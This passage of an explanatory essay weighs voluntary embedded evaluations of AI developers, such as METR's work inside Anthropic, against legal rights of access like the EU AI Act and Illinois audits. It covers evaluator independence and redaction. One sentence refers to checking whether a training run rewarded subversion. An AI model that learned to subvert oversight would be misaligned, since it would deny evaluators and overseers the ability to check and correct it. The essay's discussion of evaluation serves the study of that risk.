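The best argument for voluntary access is that it already exists. METR was working inside Anthropic in August 2026, whereas the yearly audits Illinois will require don't start until 2028. A negotiated arrangement can also give evaluators more access than the law requires, and its terms can change as they learn what they need. Employees may speak more openly to researchers they trust than to an official who could fine their employer.

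The obvious weakness of this arrangement is that the company can end it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority and the bank can't remove them. Gyges points out that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away, and argues that six or so people are too few to check such a company. Evaluators who want to be invited back also have a reason to be lenient, as New York's auditors do. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, kept its access, and criticised the company again in November, which counts against the strongest version of this worry. But neither criticism stopped a product launch, and nobody knows how Anthropic would react to one that did.

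Some proposals would make voluntary evaluations more consistent. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make it easier to compare evaluators' independence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute, as auditors do in other industries. Cotra thinks this is premature because companies' current claims are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. The two approaches seem compatible, since Apollo can check whether a particular training run rewarded subversion while METR investigates questions on which companies have made no clear claim. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, says access is of little use without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

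A legal right of access would solve the problem of withdrawal. The EU AI Act already gives the European Commission a version of this right for general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. But a right of access doesn't by itself give the public any evidence, since a regulator may keep its findings confidential. At present, the company being evaluated makes the final decision on most redactions. A law could give that decision to a regulator or a neutral panel that had read the full report. METR's redacted evidence on the speed of Anthropic's research would be a good first case.
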